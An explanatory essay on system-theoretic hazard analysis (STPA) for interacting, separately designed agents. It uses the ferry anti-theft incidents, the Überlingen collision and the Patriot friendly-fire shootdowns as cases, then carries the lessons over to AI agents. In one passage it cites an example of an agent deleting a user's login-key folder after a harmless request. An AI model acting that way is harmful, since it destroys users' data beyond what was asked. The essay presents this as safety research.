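# Hazard analysis for interactions between separately designed AI agents

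## Hazard analysis, and what changes when agents have different designers

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, describes it in *An STPA Primer* (2013) as "investigating an accident before it happens". Engineers use it on aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear power stations, and its older methods were developed for parts that break. A newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), also covers accidents in which every part works as its designers intended but the way the parts affect one another causes harm. STPA may therefore suit a problem that artificial intelligence has made common, in which programs from different companies act on their own and interact on the same road, market or computer network.

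The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a small incident of the same kind, without any AI, in Washington State. Car ferries there came to a standstill because passengers could not drive their rental cars off. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars during the crossing, and the ferries had to wait for tow trucks. Nothing in the cars or the ferries had failed, and the ferries' designers had no connection with the device's designers.

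Leveson and Thomas don't give a date or name the company. They are probably describing an episode that GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, covered in 2017. If so, it was smaller than they make it sound. Three cars from ReachNow, BMW's car-sharing service, got stuck on ferries one Saturday evening. Tow trucks removed two, and the third drove off. ReachNow attributed at least some of the trouble to a security feature in the cars.

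This case illustrates the basic terms. A loss is an outcome that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable, such as a missed journey or, for the rental company, a stolen car. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. Cars that cannot leave the deck are a hazard because, although they may delay nobody late at night on a half-empty ferry, they hold up everyone in a single-file lane with a full load behind them. A controller is a person, program or organisation that acts on a process to keep it within limits. The driver and the anti-theft device are both controllers. Feedback is the information a controller receives about the process, here the signals for motion and engine state. The controller uses feedback to form a process model, which is its picture of the state of the process. The device interpreted motion with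 the engine off as theft, so its process model was wrong although the signals were correct.

### Methods that look for failures

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the parts of a system, work out how each could fail, and trace the effects. To build a fault tree, they start with an unwanted event and work back through "and" and "or" branches to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a team considers the effects of deviations from the design, such as a flow, pressure or temperature that is higher or lower than intended.

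An FMEA of the anti-theft device would include a sensor that misses a theft and one that reports motion in a stationary car, but not one that correctly reports motion on a ferry. A fault tree for "car will not start" could include the device, but only if the person drawing the tree already knew how a ferry affects the device. HAZOP comes closest because movement is a deviation for a parked car, but a ferry is supposed to move.

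Engineers often attach probabilities to these analyses, which makes sense only if failures occur at random. Leveson and Thomas point out that software and people do not fail at random, and even for hardware the figures can mislead. One manufacturer calculated that the cells of an aircraft battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

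The older methods divide a system into parts, study each part separately, and combine the results. This approach works well elsewhere in engineering, but Leveson and Thomas list four assumptions it depends on. Three of them do not hold at all in the ferry case.

| Assumption behind decomposition | The ferry case |
|---|---|
| Each component operates independently, and each event depends only on its neighbours in the chain | Broken. What the device does depends on whether the ship is under way. |
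| Components act the same when examined alone as they do within the whole | Broken. On a street, the device disables cars that somebody is rolling or towing away. On a ferry, it disables cars whose rightful drivers are on board. |
| There are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions | Broken. Ship and device exchange no signal. The ship affects the device by moving the car. |
| Analysts can examine interactions in pairs and then combine them | Doubtful. Someone who thought to pair the ferry with the device would have found the problem, but neither designer had a reason to. |

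The assumptions were close enough to true for the electromechanical systems of the 1960s. Software has since made it easy to connect many more components, and Leveson proposed a different account of how accidents happen, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) sets out. STAMP treats safety as a matter of control, whereas the older models treat it as a matter of reliability. In STAMP, an accident happens because neither people nor the design enforced some condition on how the parts behave and interact. The model has three main elements: the safety constraints that have to hold, the hierarchy of controllers that enforces them, and the process models those controllers act on. A broken part can still cause an accident, but it is only one of several ways to lose control.

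Leveson and Thomas use air traffic as an illustration. If every airline chose its own routes and times, too many aircraft would arrive at Chicago or Heathrow at five in the afternoon. No aircraft would be defective, so making individual aircraft more reliable would not help. Air traffic control keeps aircraft apart, even when that delays a particular flight.

STPA is the hazard analysis method that Leveson built on STAMP. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons it found every scenario the older methods found, and more. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) defines the terminology, steps and expected results, and companies may use it to meet contractual or regulatory requirements.

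### The ferry case in four steps

Leveson and Thomas use the ferry only to show what the older methods miss. Their four steps apply to it fairly easily, as long as one analyst can look at the ship, crew, drivers, cars and devices together.

**Losses and hazards.** The analyst first identifies the losses that stakeholders want to avoid. Here, these are ferry passengers failing to complete their journeys (L-1) and the rental company losing cars (L-2). The analyst then identifies the hazards that could lead to them, which are that cars cannot leave the deck after the ferry docks (H-1, leading to L-1) and that a person with no right to a car can take it away (H-2, leading to L-2). A hazard must be a state that the designers could prevent and would never want. "Cars are on a ferry" is not a hazard because the ferry is meant to carry cars. "The device has a fault" is not one either because it is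 only one possible cause, and naming causes this early tends to hide the others. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint on the whole system, so H-1 becomes the requirement that cars must be able to leave the deck after the ferry docks.

**Control structure.** The next step is to draw a diagram showing the controllers, what each can do to the others or to the process, and what feedback each receives. The deck crew direct drivers on and off, and can see the cars. Drivers start, stop and lock their cars. The device can immobilise or release a car, and receives signals about motion, engine and doors. The rental company sets the device's rules and hears from drivers who ring for help. An arrow means only that a command or report can pass, not that anyone will obey the command or that the report will be true.

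Leveson and Thomas remark that drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw, and in this case it is. The diagram has no line between the ferry and the device in either direction. The device therefore gets no signal that it is aboard a ship, and the crew get no signal that it has immobilised a car, so they find out when the queue does not move.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst then takes each action in the diagram and looks for contexts in which it would create a hazard, because the controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it, or applies it for too long or too short a time. For the device's action "immobilise the car", the results could look like this:

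| How the action is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The device does not immobilise a car that a thief has rolled out of its parking space | H-2 |
| Given | The device immobilises a car while the ferry is carrying it | H-1 |
| Mistimed | The device immobilises a car only after the thief has driven it out of reach | H-2 |
| Too long or too short | The device keeps a car immobilised after the ferry has docked and the rightful driver wants to leave | H-1 |

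Every row names a context because immobilising a car is sometimes the right action. The context must be the actual situation, even if the controller's process model differs. The table also shows a conflict, since removing the device would eliminate H-1 but leave the company exposed to H-2. A rental company working alone would probably list only the theft rows, and a ferry operator working alone would not include the device in its diagram.

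Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete, but this completeness applies to one controller's action at a time. The method needs to be extended to cover hazards that arise from two controllers' actions together when each action is acceptable alone.

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst explains how each unsafe action could happen. Leveson and Thomas warn against merely listing causes such as "sensor fault", because accidents usually require several conditions at once. In a scenario for the second row, the driver parks on the ferry's deck, switches off the engine and closes the doors. When the ferry sails, the sensors correctly report motion with the engine off. The device has no input that would distinguish a crossing from a theft, so its process model changes to "theft" and it immobilises the car. When the ferry docks, the driver cannot start the car, which blocks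 the lane behind it.

A scenario can also begin with a correct command that has no effect. Suppose the company lets drivers use a phone app to release a car. The driver sends the release in good time, but the car has no network connection below deck, so the result is again H-1. A better theft rule would reduce how often drivers need to release a car, but it would not fix the connection.

Analysts use the scenarios to derive safety constraints, which are conditions that must hold if the system is to avoid the hazard, and assign each one to someone able to enforce it. In the ferry case, the anti-theft device must not prevent a car from leaving after a crossing, and the rental company must ensure this. The constraint doesn't specify how, so the company might add a ferry mode, use the car's location, or change what counts as theft. As a stopgap in 2017, ReachNow advised customers to keep its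 cars off ferries or, if they took one aboard anyway, to carry their key card and leave a door unlocked.

### What STPA takes for granted

For convenience, that exercise imagined an analyst who could look inside both the ferry operation and the device. STPA normally assumes that such an analyst exists and that an owner can change whatever turns out to be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to draw the system's boundary around the parts its designers have some control over, and they restrict hazards to states within that control. Every planned change has to go through a hazard analysis. They write that systems theory suits systems where "the basic design is known and changes are controlled".

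A hazard analysis doesn't require full knowledge of the system at the outset. It can begin with a single controller, a single action and a single process, and the best time to begin is before anyone has settled the details. When the analysts are working on their own design, they can fill in the missing details later, taking the results of the analysis into account. They can't do this when the missing details are another company's trade secrets.

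Leveson and Thomas would not accept that this calls for a separate theory. They regard a "system of systems" as just a system, to which the same methods apply. They are right as a matter of definition. An analyst can draw one boundary around the ferry operator and the rental company, and STAMP already includes regulation, insurance and the courts among the means of control. The practical difficulty is that someone has to know enough to complete the diagram, and someone has to be able to act on it.

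In *Towards Safe and Secure Systems of Systems*, for example, Kobetski and Axelsson (2017) applied STAMP to a simplified platoon of two trucks, in which one follows the other at a very short distance to save fuel. A central route manager tells trucks to form or dissolve a platoon, and in each truck both a driver and an automatic controller can brake and accelerate. They found 34 unsafe control actions even in this small model. The design documents did not settle whether a driver has to approve a new platoon, so Kobetski and Axelsson marked that part of the diagram with a dashed line. They also left a placeholder for a higher-level controller that might appear later.

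Other gaps concerned ownership. When different organisations own and maintain the vehicles, they have to negotiate the safety requirements, and it is often unclear who should verify that each organisation has met them. There may be nobody in charge of safety. Kobetski and Axelsson considered STAMP a promising base that still needed work, including a structured way to weigh one owner's safety requirements against another's. Their study was a paper exercise, so it identifies the missing information but does not show how much harm the gaps would do in practice. Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, in *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems*, write with fleets of earth-moving machines in mind and also observe that current methods concentrate on single systems.

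### Agents from different makers

An AI agent is an AI system that repeatedly observes, decides and acts towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Examples include self-driving taxis and programs that use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to book travel or maintain a server. *AutoSpec* (2026), a paper on safety rules for language-model agents, describes these agents as a model, a set of tools and a loop in which the model's output selects a tool and software runs it, repeating until the task is done.

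The anti-theft device followed a rule that a programmer had written, so anyone with the code could have read the rule and thought of ferries. A trained model contains no such rule. Its developers adjust a huge number of numerical settings until the model performs well on examples and practice tasks, and nobody can yet reliably predict from those settings what the model will do in a new situation. Developers also write specifications and instructions describing the behaviour they want, but training achieves it only approximately. The model's choices usually involve some chance too, so the same request can lead to different actions on different days. An agent may therefore do something unsafe after a harmless request, as *AutoSpec* warns. Its evidence is a set of records of whole sessions, sorted into safe and unsafe by what the agent did. A session in which the agent deletes the folder with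 the user's login keys is unsafe, whatever the agent's instructions were.

Researchers have only recently started to apply STPA to advanced AI, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Kang and Hong (2026) propose using STPA to find the hazards in an agent's workflow, then turning the resulting requirements into rules that software can enforce about where data may go and in what order the agent may use its tools. Such rules can limit an unpredictable model without predicting its behavior, but enforcing them requires control over the software around it. A company has that control for its own agent but not for anyone else's.

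Agents are separately designed when their models, instructions or surrounding software come from different parties that made no joint safety analysis. For example, two shops that license the same language model but write their own instructions for it have separately designed agents. To each shop, the other's agent is the counterpart agent. The agents' shared environment is anything both can observe or change, such as a road, a market, a server or a stock of goods. Each shop can still run STPA on its own side, but without several things that a single design team would have.

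One difference is access to the counterpart's design. To act safely, an agent needs some model of what the other will do, for instance when an offer goes unanswered, and without the design it can only infer this from past behaviour. Not knowing how a system will act is dangerous even within one organisation. Leveson and Thomas describe a US Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead. An antenna was in the way, so the software instead fired a live missile from a better position. Apparently nobody knew that it could make the substitution. Somebody could have looked up the rule that software followed, whereas even the maker of a trained model has no complete rule to look up.

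Separately designed components may also lack a shared meaning for the signals they exchange. Leveson and Thomas take an example from two specialists at the US Federal Aviation Administration, Gregg Bartley and Barbara Lingberg. On some aircraft, functions from different manufacturers share a signal called "flaps extended". It might mean that the flaps have reached their first extended position, or only that they have left the retracted one. It might also refer to the pilot's lever instead of the flaps. The flaps can take 5 to 10 seconds to reach position, and after a hydraulic failure the lever may move without the flaps. The interface document specifies the signal's format and timing but not the logic that produces it.

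This sort of mismatch is even more likely when agents exchange ordinary language. If one agent reports goods as "reserved", its designer may mean that they are on hold for an hour, while the other agent's designer may take it to mean that they are sold. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that AI developers could establish common terminology, definitions and system boundaries for their analyses. That would help analysts understand one another, but the agents' messages would still need agreed definitions.

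Separately designed agents may also lack a common authority. Airlines compete, but air traffic control can instruct any of their aircraft. Washington State Ferries had no comparable authority over ReachNow. It could warn drivers, and it offered to work with the company on a solution, but it could not change the device.

Another problem is notice of updates. The meaning of Bartley and Lingberg's signal could change if the manufacturer began to compute it from the lever position, yet the interface document would stay the same. Only the engineers on the receiving side could judge the consequences, and they might never hear of the change. Leveson and Thomas add that manufacturers can update some aircraft software over the internet without involving the pilot or the airline's maintenance staff. AI services have the same problem. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the four types of unsafe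 control action to an AI tool that assists with hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include results silently attributed to different model versions and a set of governing principles that changes between runs. Both arise inside a single tool, where one team could at least log the changes.

A change of this kind led to a second incident on the ferries. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the operator asked drivers to stay in their cars to avoid crowding on the upper decks. A driver using another car-sharing service, GIG, stayed in the car with the engine off and the doors unlocked. GIG's anti-theft feature activates when a car is unlocked with the ignition off, so the car would not restart, GeekWire reported. The driver made the 20-minute crossing three times while on the phone to customer service, and according to a deckhand the stuck car kept 15 or 20 other vehicles from boarding. Leaving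 the doors unlocked had helped cause the problem, although ReachNow had recommended an unlocked door in 2017 as a way to avoid it. The ferry operator's spokesman had not yet heard of the incident.

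## The Überlingen air collision: two sources of instruction

Air traffic control can give orders to any airline's aircraft, an authority the ferry operator never had over rental cars. That authority is less effective if a second source of instructions can contradict the orders. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board. An air traffic controller had told one crew to descend, and a device in their cockpit had instructed them to climb.

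That crew was flying a Tupolev TU154M of Bashkirian Airlines from Moscow to Barcelona, with 69 people on board. The other aircraft was a Boeing 757 carrying cargo for DHL from Bergamo to Brussels, with two pilots on board. Both were cruising at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. Germany had delegated control of this part of its airspace to the Swiss control centre in Zurich. Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend when a collision is close.

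### The last fifty seconds

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the events from flight recorders, radar, radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. Five people were in the Tupolev's cockpit. A captain under supervision was flying, and an instructor in the next seat was in command and handled the radio. Behind them sat a copilot with no assigned duties. The crew had noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display more than two minutes before the collision and had worked out that it was at their altitude. The Boeing's pilots had probably not noticed the Tupolev, and their copilot had just left for the lavatory.

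| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" | |
| 21:34:49 | The instructor calls for a descent before the order from Zurich has ended | | The air traffic controller starts to order the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands "climb, climb" as the pilot pushes the nose down | TCAS commands "descend, descend", and the captain complies | The order ends |
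| 21:34:59 | The copilot points out that TCAS says climb. The instructor answers that the air traffic controller is guiding them down | | |
| 21:35:03 | The discussion stops, and the instructor acknowledges the order four seconds later | | The air traffic controller repeats the order |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS commands "increase descent" | |
| 21:35:13 | The instructor searches to the right | | The air traffic controller places the Boeing ahead to the right. It is ahead to the left |
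| 21:35:19 | | The crew report a "TCAS descent" | The air traffic controller does not hear the report |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands "increase climb", and the copilot again says so | | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

The Tupolev's crew were already carrying out one instruction when the opposite one arrived. Only the copilot questioned the descent, and the second order from Zurich cut that exchange short. BFU offers three possible reasons for the instructor's decision without choosing between them: the instructor may have trusted air traffic control, doubted that TCAS could overrule it, or not known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite command. If the last is right, the instructor's process model lacked the most important fact. The first order mentioned crossing traffic but not its altitude. After the second, when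 the Tupolev was already descending, the air traffic controller added that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet, which seemed to confirm the decision to descend.

The Boeing's captain could hear Zurich's order to the Tupolev because both aircraft used the same frequency. But the TCAS command came during the last second of that order, and the BFU thinks the captain probably did not take in what the order implied. The BFU concludes that the Boeing's crew reacted correctly.

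### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

A TCAS unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their height. The unit works out each aircraft's distance from how long the reply takes, and its direction from a directional antenna. Every second it recalculates the time left until the closest approach, which for two aircraft on a collision course is roughly the distance between them divided by their closing speed. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic alert when less than 48 seconds remain, then a command at 35 seconds if the aircraft will still pass too close. When the commands came, the Tupolev and the Boeing were 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, which left them 36 seconds.

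TCAS commands concern only climbing and descending. The units on the two aircraft coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. TCAS avoids making flight paths cross where possible, so at Überlingen it commanded the Boeing, which was about 50 feet lower, to descend. The designers assumed that pilots would react within five seconds. According to simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, these first commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them.

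TCAS could also reverse its commands if the situation changed, but only under strict conditions, because frequent reversals would have made pilots trust it less. One condition was that the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended almost level with each other, so they never met this condition. The units strengthened their original commands, but they did not coordinate this step. The Boeing's "increase descent" came 14 seconds before the Tupolev's "increase climb", and following it brought the two aircraft closer in height.

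Nobody in Zurich could see any of these commands. The TCAS equipment included an automatic link to the ground, but it was not yet in use, so the air traffic controller depended on radar and on what the pilots said. The radar picture changed only every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing descending until 21:35:24. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the command came, and the frequency was then busy, so the crew did not report their descent until 23 seconds after the command. Both pilots began speaking at once, and the rest of their message coincided with a call from a third aircraft on another frequency. By then the air traffic controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned to the third aircraft.

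The early guidance on TCAS may explain why this gap seemed tolerable. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account of the accident's lessons by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, cites a Boeing 757 manual supplement that puts the typical change of height in response to TCAS at 300 to 500 feet. Such a small change would have made little difference to air traffic control. At Überlingen, both aircraft descended about 1,100 feet before they collided.

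An active link would have come too late to stop the first order to the Tupolev. It might have stopped the second, which came seven seconds after the TCAS commands. But the BFU doubts that the controller could have worked out a reliable new instruction in the time left, even if the controller had known that both aircraft were descending.

### Two controllers and no agreed priority

In an STPA control structure, the Zurich air traffic controller is above both crews, sends them orders by radio, and gets feedback from radar and their reports. The TCAS unit in each cockpit is also a controller above its crew. It gives commands by voice and on a display, and gets feedback from the other aircraft's transponder. The diagram links the two TCAS units to each other but not to Zurich. The Tupolev's crew receives commands from both Zurich and its TCAS unit, and the diagram does not show which takes precedence.

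Either source of instructions would have been enough if both crews had followed it:

| | Boeing stays level, as Zurich expected | Boeing descends, as TCAS commanded |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev descends, as Zurich ordered** | No collision, in BFU's judgement | Collision |
| **Tupolev climbs, as TCAS commanded** | Probably no collision | No collision, in Eurocontrol's simulations |

The lower-left entry is inferred from the expectation that a climbing aircraft should clear a level one. The upper-right entry is an unsafe combination of control actions, meaning actions by two or more controllers that are hazardous together even if each is acceptable alone. The order from Zurich was late, but BFU found that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

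The rules did not prevent this combination. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, described TCAS in its operating procedures as an aid to pilots and left them free to use their "best judgement". ICAO did warn against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS command, but it put the warning in an annex of mainly technical specifications. It also told air traffic controllers not to redirect an aircraft whose pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but this could not help until the controller received the report.

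The manuals were no clearer. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, yet told pilots to follow its commands when the two disagreed. The Tupolev's manual described visual lookout and obedience to air traffic control as the most important ways to avoid a collision, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command. It ranked warnings of approaching ground above TCAS but did not specify whether TCAS or air traffic control took priority.

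Under a Russian right-of-way rule, if two aircraft were on a collision course at the same height, the pilot who saw the other on the left had to descend and the pilot who saw the other on the right had to climb. At Überlingen, this rule would also have sent the Tupolev down and the Boeing up, the reverse of the TCAS commands. But German rules applied there, and BFU concluded that right of way had no practical significance in the accident.

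The Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, had already advised pilots in 1998 to follow TCAS if they received conflicting instructions. But this was only guidance, and neither Russia nor Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, belonged to the group.

The FAA attributes the collision largely to opposite training: one airline taught its crews to prioritise air traffic control, and the other taught them to prioritise TCAS. The contradictions in the Tupolev's manual complicate that explanation. The Boeing crew's guidance was more consistent, but it also left the final decision to the captain. Neither crew had practised handling a conflict between the two sources, since the Tupolev's pilots had no simulator training with TCAS and the Boeing operator's simulator exercises did not include an air traffic control order that contradicted it.

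### The night shift in Zurich

The question of priority arose only because the air traffic controller noticed the conflict too late. If the controller had given the order by 21:33:49, a minute earlier, the aircraft would have kept the required distance and TCAS would not have needed to issue any commands.

Two air traffic controllers were on duty that night, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15, a practice management had tolerated for years. The other was handling all of Zurich's airspace when a delayed Airbus needed guidance into Friedrichshafen, a nearby airport. The controller then had to work at two desks, with two radio frequencies and two radar screens set to different scales.

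Technicians were also changing the computer systems to reorganise the airspace. Their work disabled the visual warning of converging aircraft, and the air traffic controller did not know this. BFU calculates that the warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. A separate audible warning sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the control room heard it. The work had also cut off the main telephone lines, and the controller lost time trying to ring Friedrichshafen because the backup system had a fault. Two other people in the control room might have been able to help, but nobody had told the controller why they were there.

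Controllers in Karlsruhe, the neighbouring German centre, got a warning about the two aircraft at 21:33:24. They tried eleven times to phone Zurich. They could have broadcast on the international emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible air traffic controller, whom they could not reach. BFU thinks a broadcast would very probably not have prevented the collision.

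The BFU names the late order and the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS command as immediate causes, and the contradictory rules and the staffing in Zurich as underlying causes. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for Eurocontrol, puts more weight on how the Swiss prepared for the technical work. Johnson finds that the investigators said little about how a control centre should assess the risks of such an upgrade, and that the Swiss organisations missed chances to learn from two earlier near-misses. The Zurich centre's own safety unit had not heard about the work, so it made no risk assessment.

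Either adequate staffing in Zurich or a priority rule that both crews followed could therefore have prevented the collision, even if nothing else had changed.

### An earlier warning and the later repairs

Seventeen months before Überlingen, the same conflict between controller and TCAS instructions had nearly caused a much larger disaster. On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing near Yaizu, Japan, while a DC-10 of the same airline cruised nearby. According to the FAA, an air traffic controller in Tokyo responded to a conflict warning but confused the two flight numbers and told the 747 to descend. TCAS then told the 747 to climb. Its crew followed the controller, while the DC-10's crew followed their own TCAS command to descend. The crews could see each other, and just before their paths crossed, the 747 dived to pass below the DC-10. Nine people on the 747 were seriously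 injured.

Both aircraft in the Japanese incident belonged to one airline, so the conflict can't depend on two companies having different manuals. Visibility may explain why the outcomes differed. At Überlingen the crews could see each other's lights, but in the dark they could not judge height or closing speed until the last few seconds. The Japanese investigators recommended to ICAO that pilots always comply with TCAS, but they published this a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

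In October 2002 the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS even if air traffic control told them to do something else. ICAO adopted stronger procedures in March 2003, which took effect on 27 November that year, with an emphasis on following TCAS commands and never manoeuvring in the opposite direction.

The software took longer to change, although engineers had developed new reversal logic before the accident. Eurocontrol calculated that this logic would have reversed the commands at Überlingen and separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed the new command. Version 7.1 of TCAS, published in June 2008, allowed more reversals when two aircraft climb or descend together. It also replaced the command "adjust vertical speed", which pilots sometimes followed in the wrong direction, with "level off".

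In 2004 the BFU recommended that ICAO begin developing an automatic link to the ground to tell air traffic controllers about TCAS commands, but the actions that the FAA lists as following the accident do not include one. The priority rule makes the link less critical, since pilots should now disregard an order that contradicts TCAS. Without the link, a controller can still give such an order unknowingly.

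### What carries over to AI agents

Aviation was well placed to avoid this accident. It had one international body to write the rules, and both aircraft carried the same TCAS model from the same manufacturer. People had also foreseen the conflict, since the European guidance and the manufacturer's guide both explained how to handle it. So a hazard analysis can identify a conflict of authority years before anyone settles it for everyone involved.

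AI agents could get into a similar conflict. Suppose two companies' agents each run a copy of an online service on a shared server, and at least one copy has to stay up. When memory runs short, a coordinating program tells the first agent to shut down its copy and the second to keep running. Meanwhile, the second agent's owner notices the shortage and orders it to shut down. If the first agent obeys the program and the second obeys its owner, the service stops, although either instruction alone would have freed memory and kept one copy running.

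An analyst could look for this hazard by finding every agent that takes instructions from more than one controller. For each, the analyst would ask which instruction takes priority, whether the counterpart agent uses the same ranking, and whether a controller will know when its instruction has been overridden. The second company can rank the instructions its own agent receives, but that doesn't determine what the first company's agent will do. Deciding who could impose a common ranking is a question of governance, and AI agents have no established equivalent of ICAO.

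The comparison with AI agents is limited because TCAS worked as designed at Überlingen and people chose between the instructions, whereas an AI agent would make that choice itself. A trained model follows instructions only approximately, so a ranking in its written instructions would be rather like the rule in a pilot's manual. Software outside the model could enforce the ranking more reliably by blocking the lower-ranked command. One collision and one near-collision also cannot show how often unsettled priorities cause harm, in aviation or elsewhere.

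Many software agents, unlike aircraft, can stop and ask, but stopping is safe only if it is compatible with what the other agent is doing. The Tupolev would probably have survived if it had levelled off, because the Boeing was already descending beneath it. But in the server example, an agent that shuts down its copy while it waits for an answer causes the outage that the coordinating program was meant to prevent.

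## The Patriot friendly-fire accident and the study of coordination

Nine months after the Überlingen collision, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American missile battery shot down a British aircraft that had not answered its request for identification. The battery's crew had mistaken the aircraft for an enemy missile, and nothing corrected the mistake in time. Unlike the pilots at Überlingen, the two sides had not received conflicting instructions.

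The battery was part of Patriot, a highly automated air defence system that Raytheon built and the US Army operated. McCarthy (2013) reconstructs the accident in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*. On 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from a combat mission over Iraq. The second, ZG710, entered Kuwaiti airspace and began to descend towards Ali Al Salem airbase. Its crew had finished their checks and noted that the switches on their identification equipment were in the correct positions. The Patriot system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The battery then sent an electronic query and received no reply. The battery's crew launched a missile in self-defence. It struck the aircraft at 23:48 and killed both people on board.

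The missing signal should have come from the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. A radar sends a coded query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder answers. The British Ministry of Defence presumed that the Tornado's IFF had a fault. In a briefing on friendly-fire incidents, the Army conceded that electronic identification had shown "low reliability", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

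### Three incidents in eleven days

Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, according to a SpaceNews article on the Pentagon's review of the incidents. The F-16 fired on the battery's radar (FlightGlobal, 2004). Each side had treated the other as a threat, although both were American. An aircraft has good reason to attack a hostile radar that has targeted it, and a battery has good reason to track an incoming missile.

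On 2 April, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Patriot had again identified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had travelled with a Patriot battery during the war, found evidence that friendly aircraft were appearing on Patriot radars as incoming missiles, a pattern that a broken transponder on one Tornado cannot explain.

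There was so much friendly air traffic that even rare mistakes were dangerous. SpaceNews reports that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and CBS-11 News reports that Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If every sortie had passed in front of a Patriot radar and the software had misclassified only one in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, almost half the number of real missiles. Many sorties probably passed no Patriot radar, so the example overstates the number, but it shows why a classifier that is nearly always right can still be wrong in a large share of its alarms.

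Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional assessment of Patriot, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the Army should have taken the system out of service until it knew why Patriot was shooting down friendly aircraft. As with removing the anti-theft device on the ferry, this would have exchanged one hazard for another, because pilots would have been safer but troops more exposed to ballistic missiles. The Army said Patriot had shot down all nine ballistic missiles it engaged.

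### Who could have corrected the error

McCarthy analysed the Tornado accident with Causal Analysis based on STAMP (CAST), the counterpart of STPA for accidents that have already happened. In CAST, analysts ask why the control structure did not prevent the loss. They first examine the equipment and its operators, then move up through each level of command. At each level they ask what people knew and why their decisions made sense to them, and they avoid assigning blame.

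In STAMP, a controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the process, and a model of it. The battery crew's goal was to protect themselves and others from missiles, and they could launch or hold fire. They observed a radar track and an unanswered query, and their process model was that the track was a missile. The model was wrong, but nothing they had observed contradicted it. If the track had been an anti-radiation missile, waiting for more information could have killed them.

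The switch position showed the Tornado's crew what they had selected but not whether the transponder was transmitting, and they had no sign that a battery had classified them as a missile. Someone higher in the chain of command who could see both the flight plan and the battery's radar track might have noticed that the supposed missile was where a returning aircraft should be. The British inquiry's findings therefore covered not only the transponder but also Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, the rules for firing at them, the battery crew's training, the battery's autonomous operation, IFF procedures, and the routes assigned to aircraft. CNAS, an American think tank, likewise attributes the two shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

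A fault tree could include most of these causes under an "and" branch: the software misclassifies the aircraft, the transponder doesn't reply, and the crew fire. But these events would not be independent, because the crew fired in response to the classification and the missing reply. They might have doubted both if they had known a Tornado was due.

### Johnson's extension of STPA

Kip Johnson, a doctoral student of Leveson's at MIT, studied this kind of dependence in a 2017 thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*. Johnson argues that when several decision-makers depend on one another, safety comes partly from how well they coordinate, but that existing safety methods gave analysts limited guidance on coordination. McCarthy's earlier thesis supports this. CAST already included a step on communication and coordination, but McCarthy gave it only about two pages,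 compared with about 17 on the levels of command above the battery.

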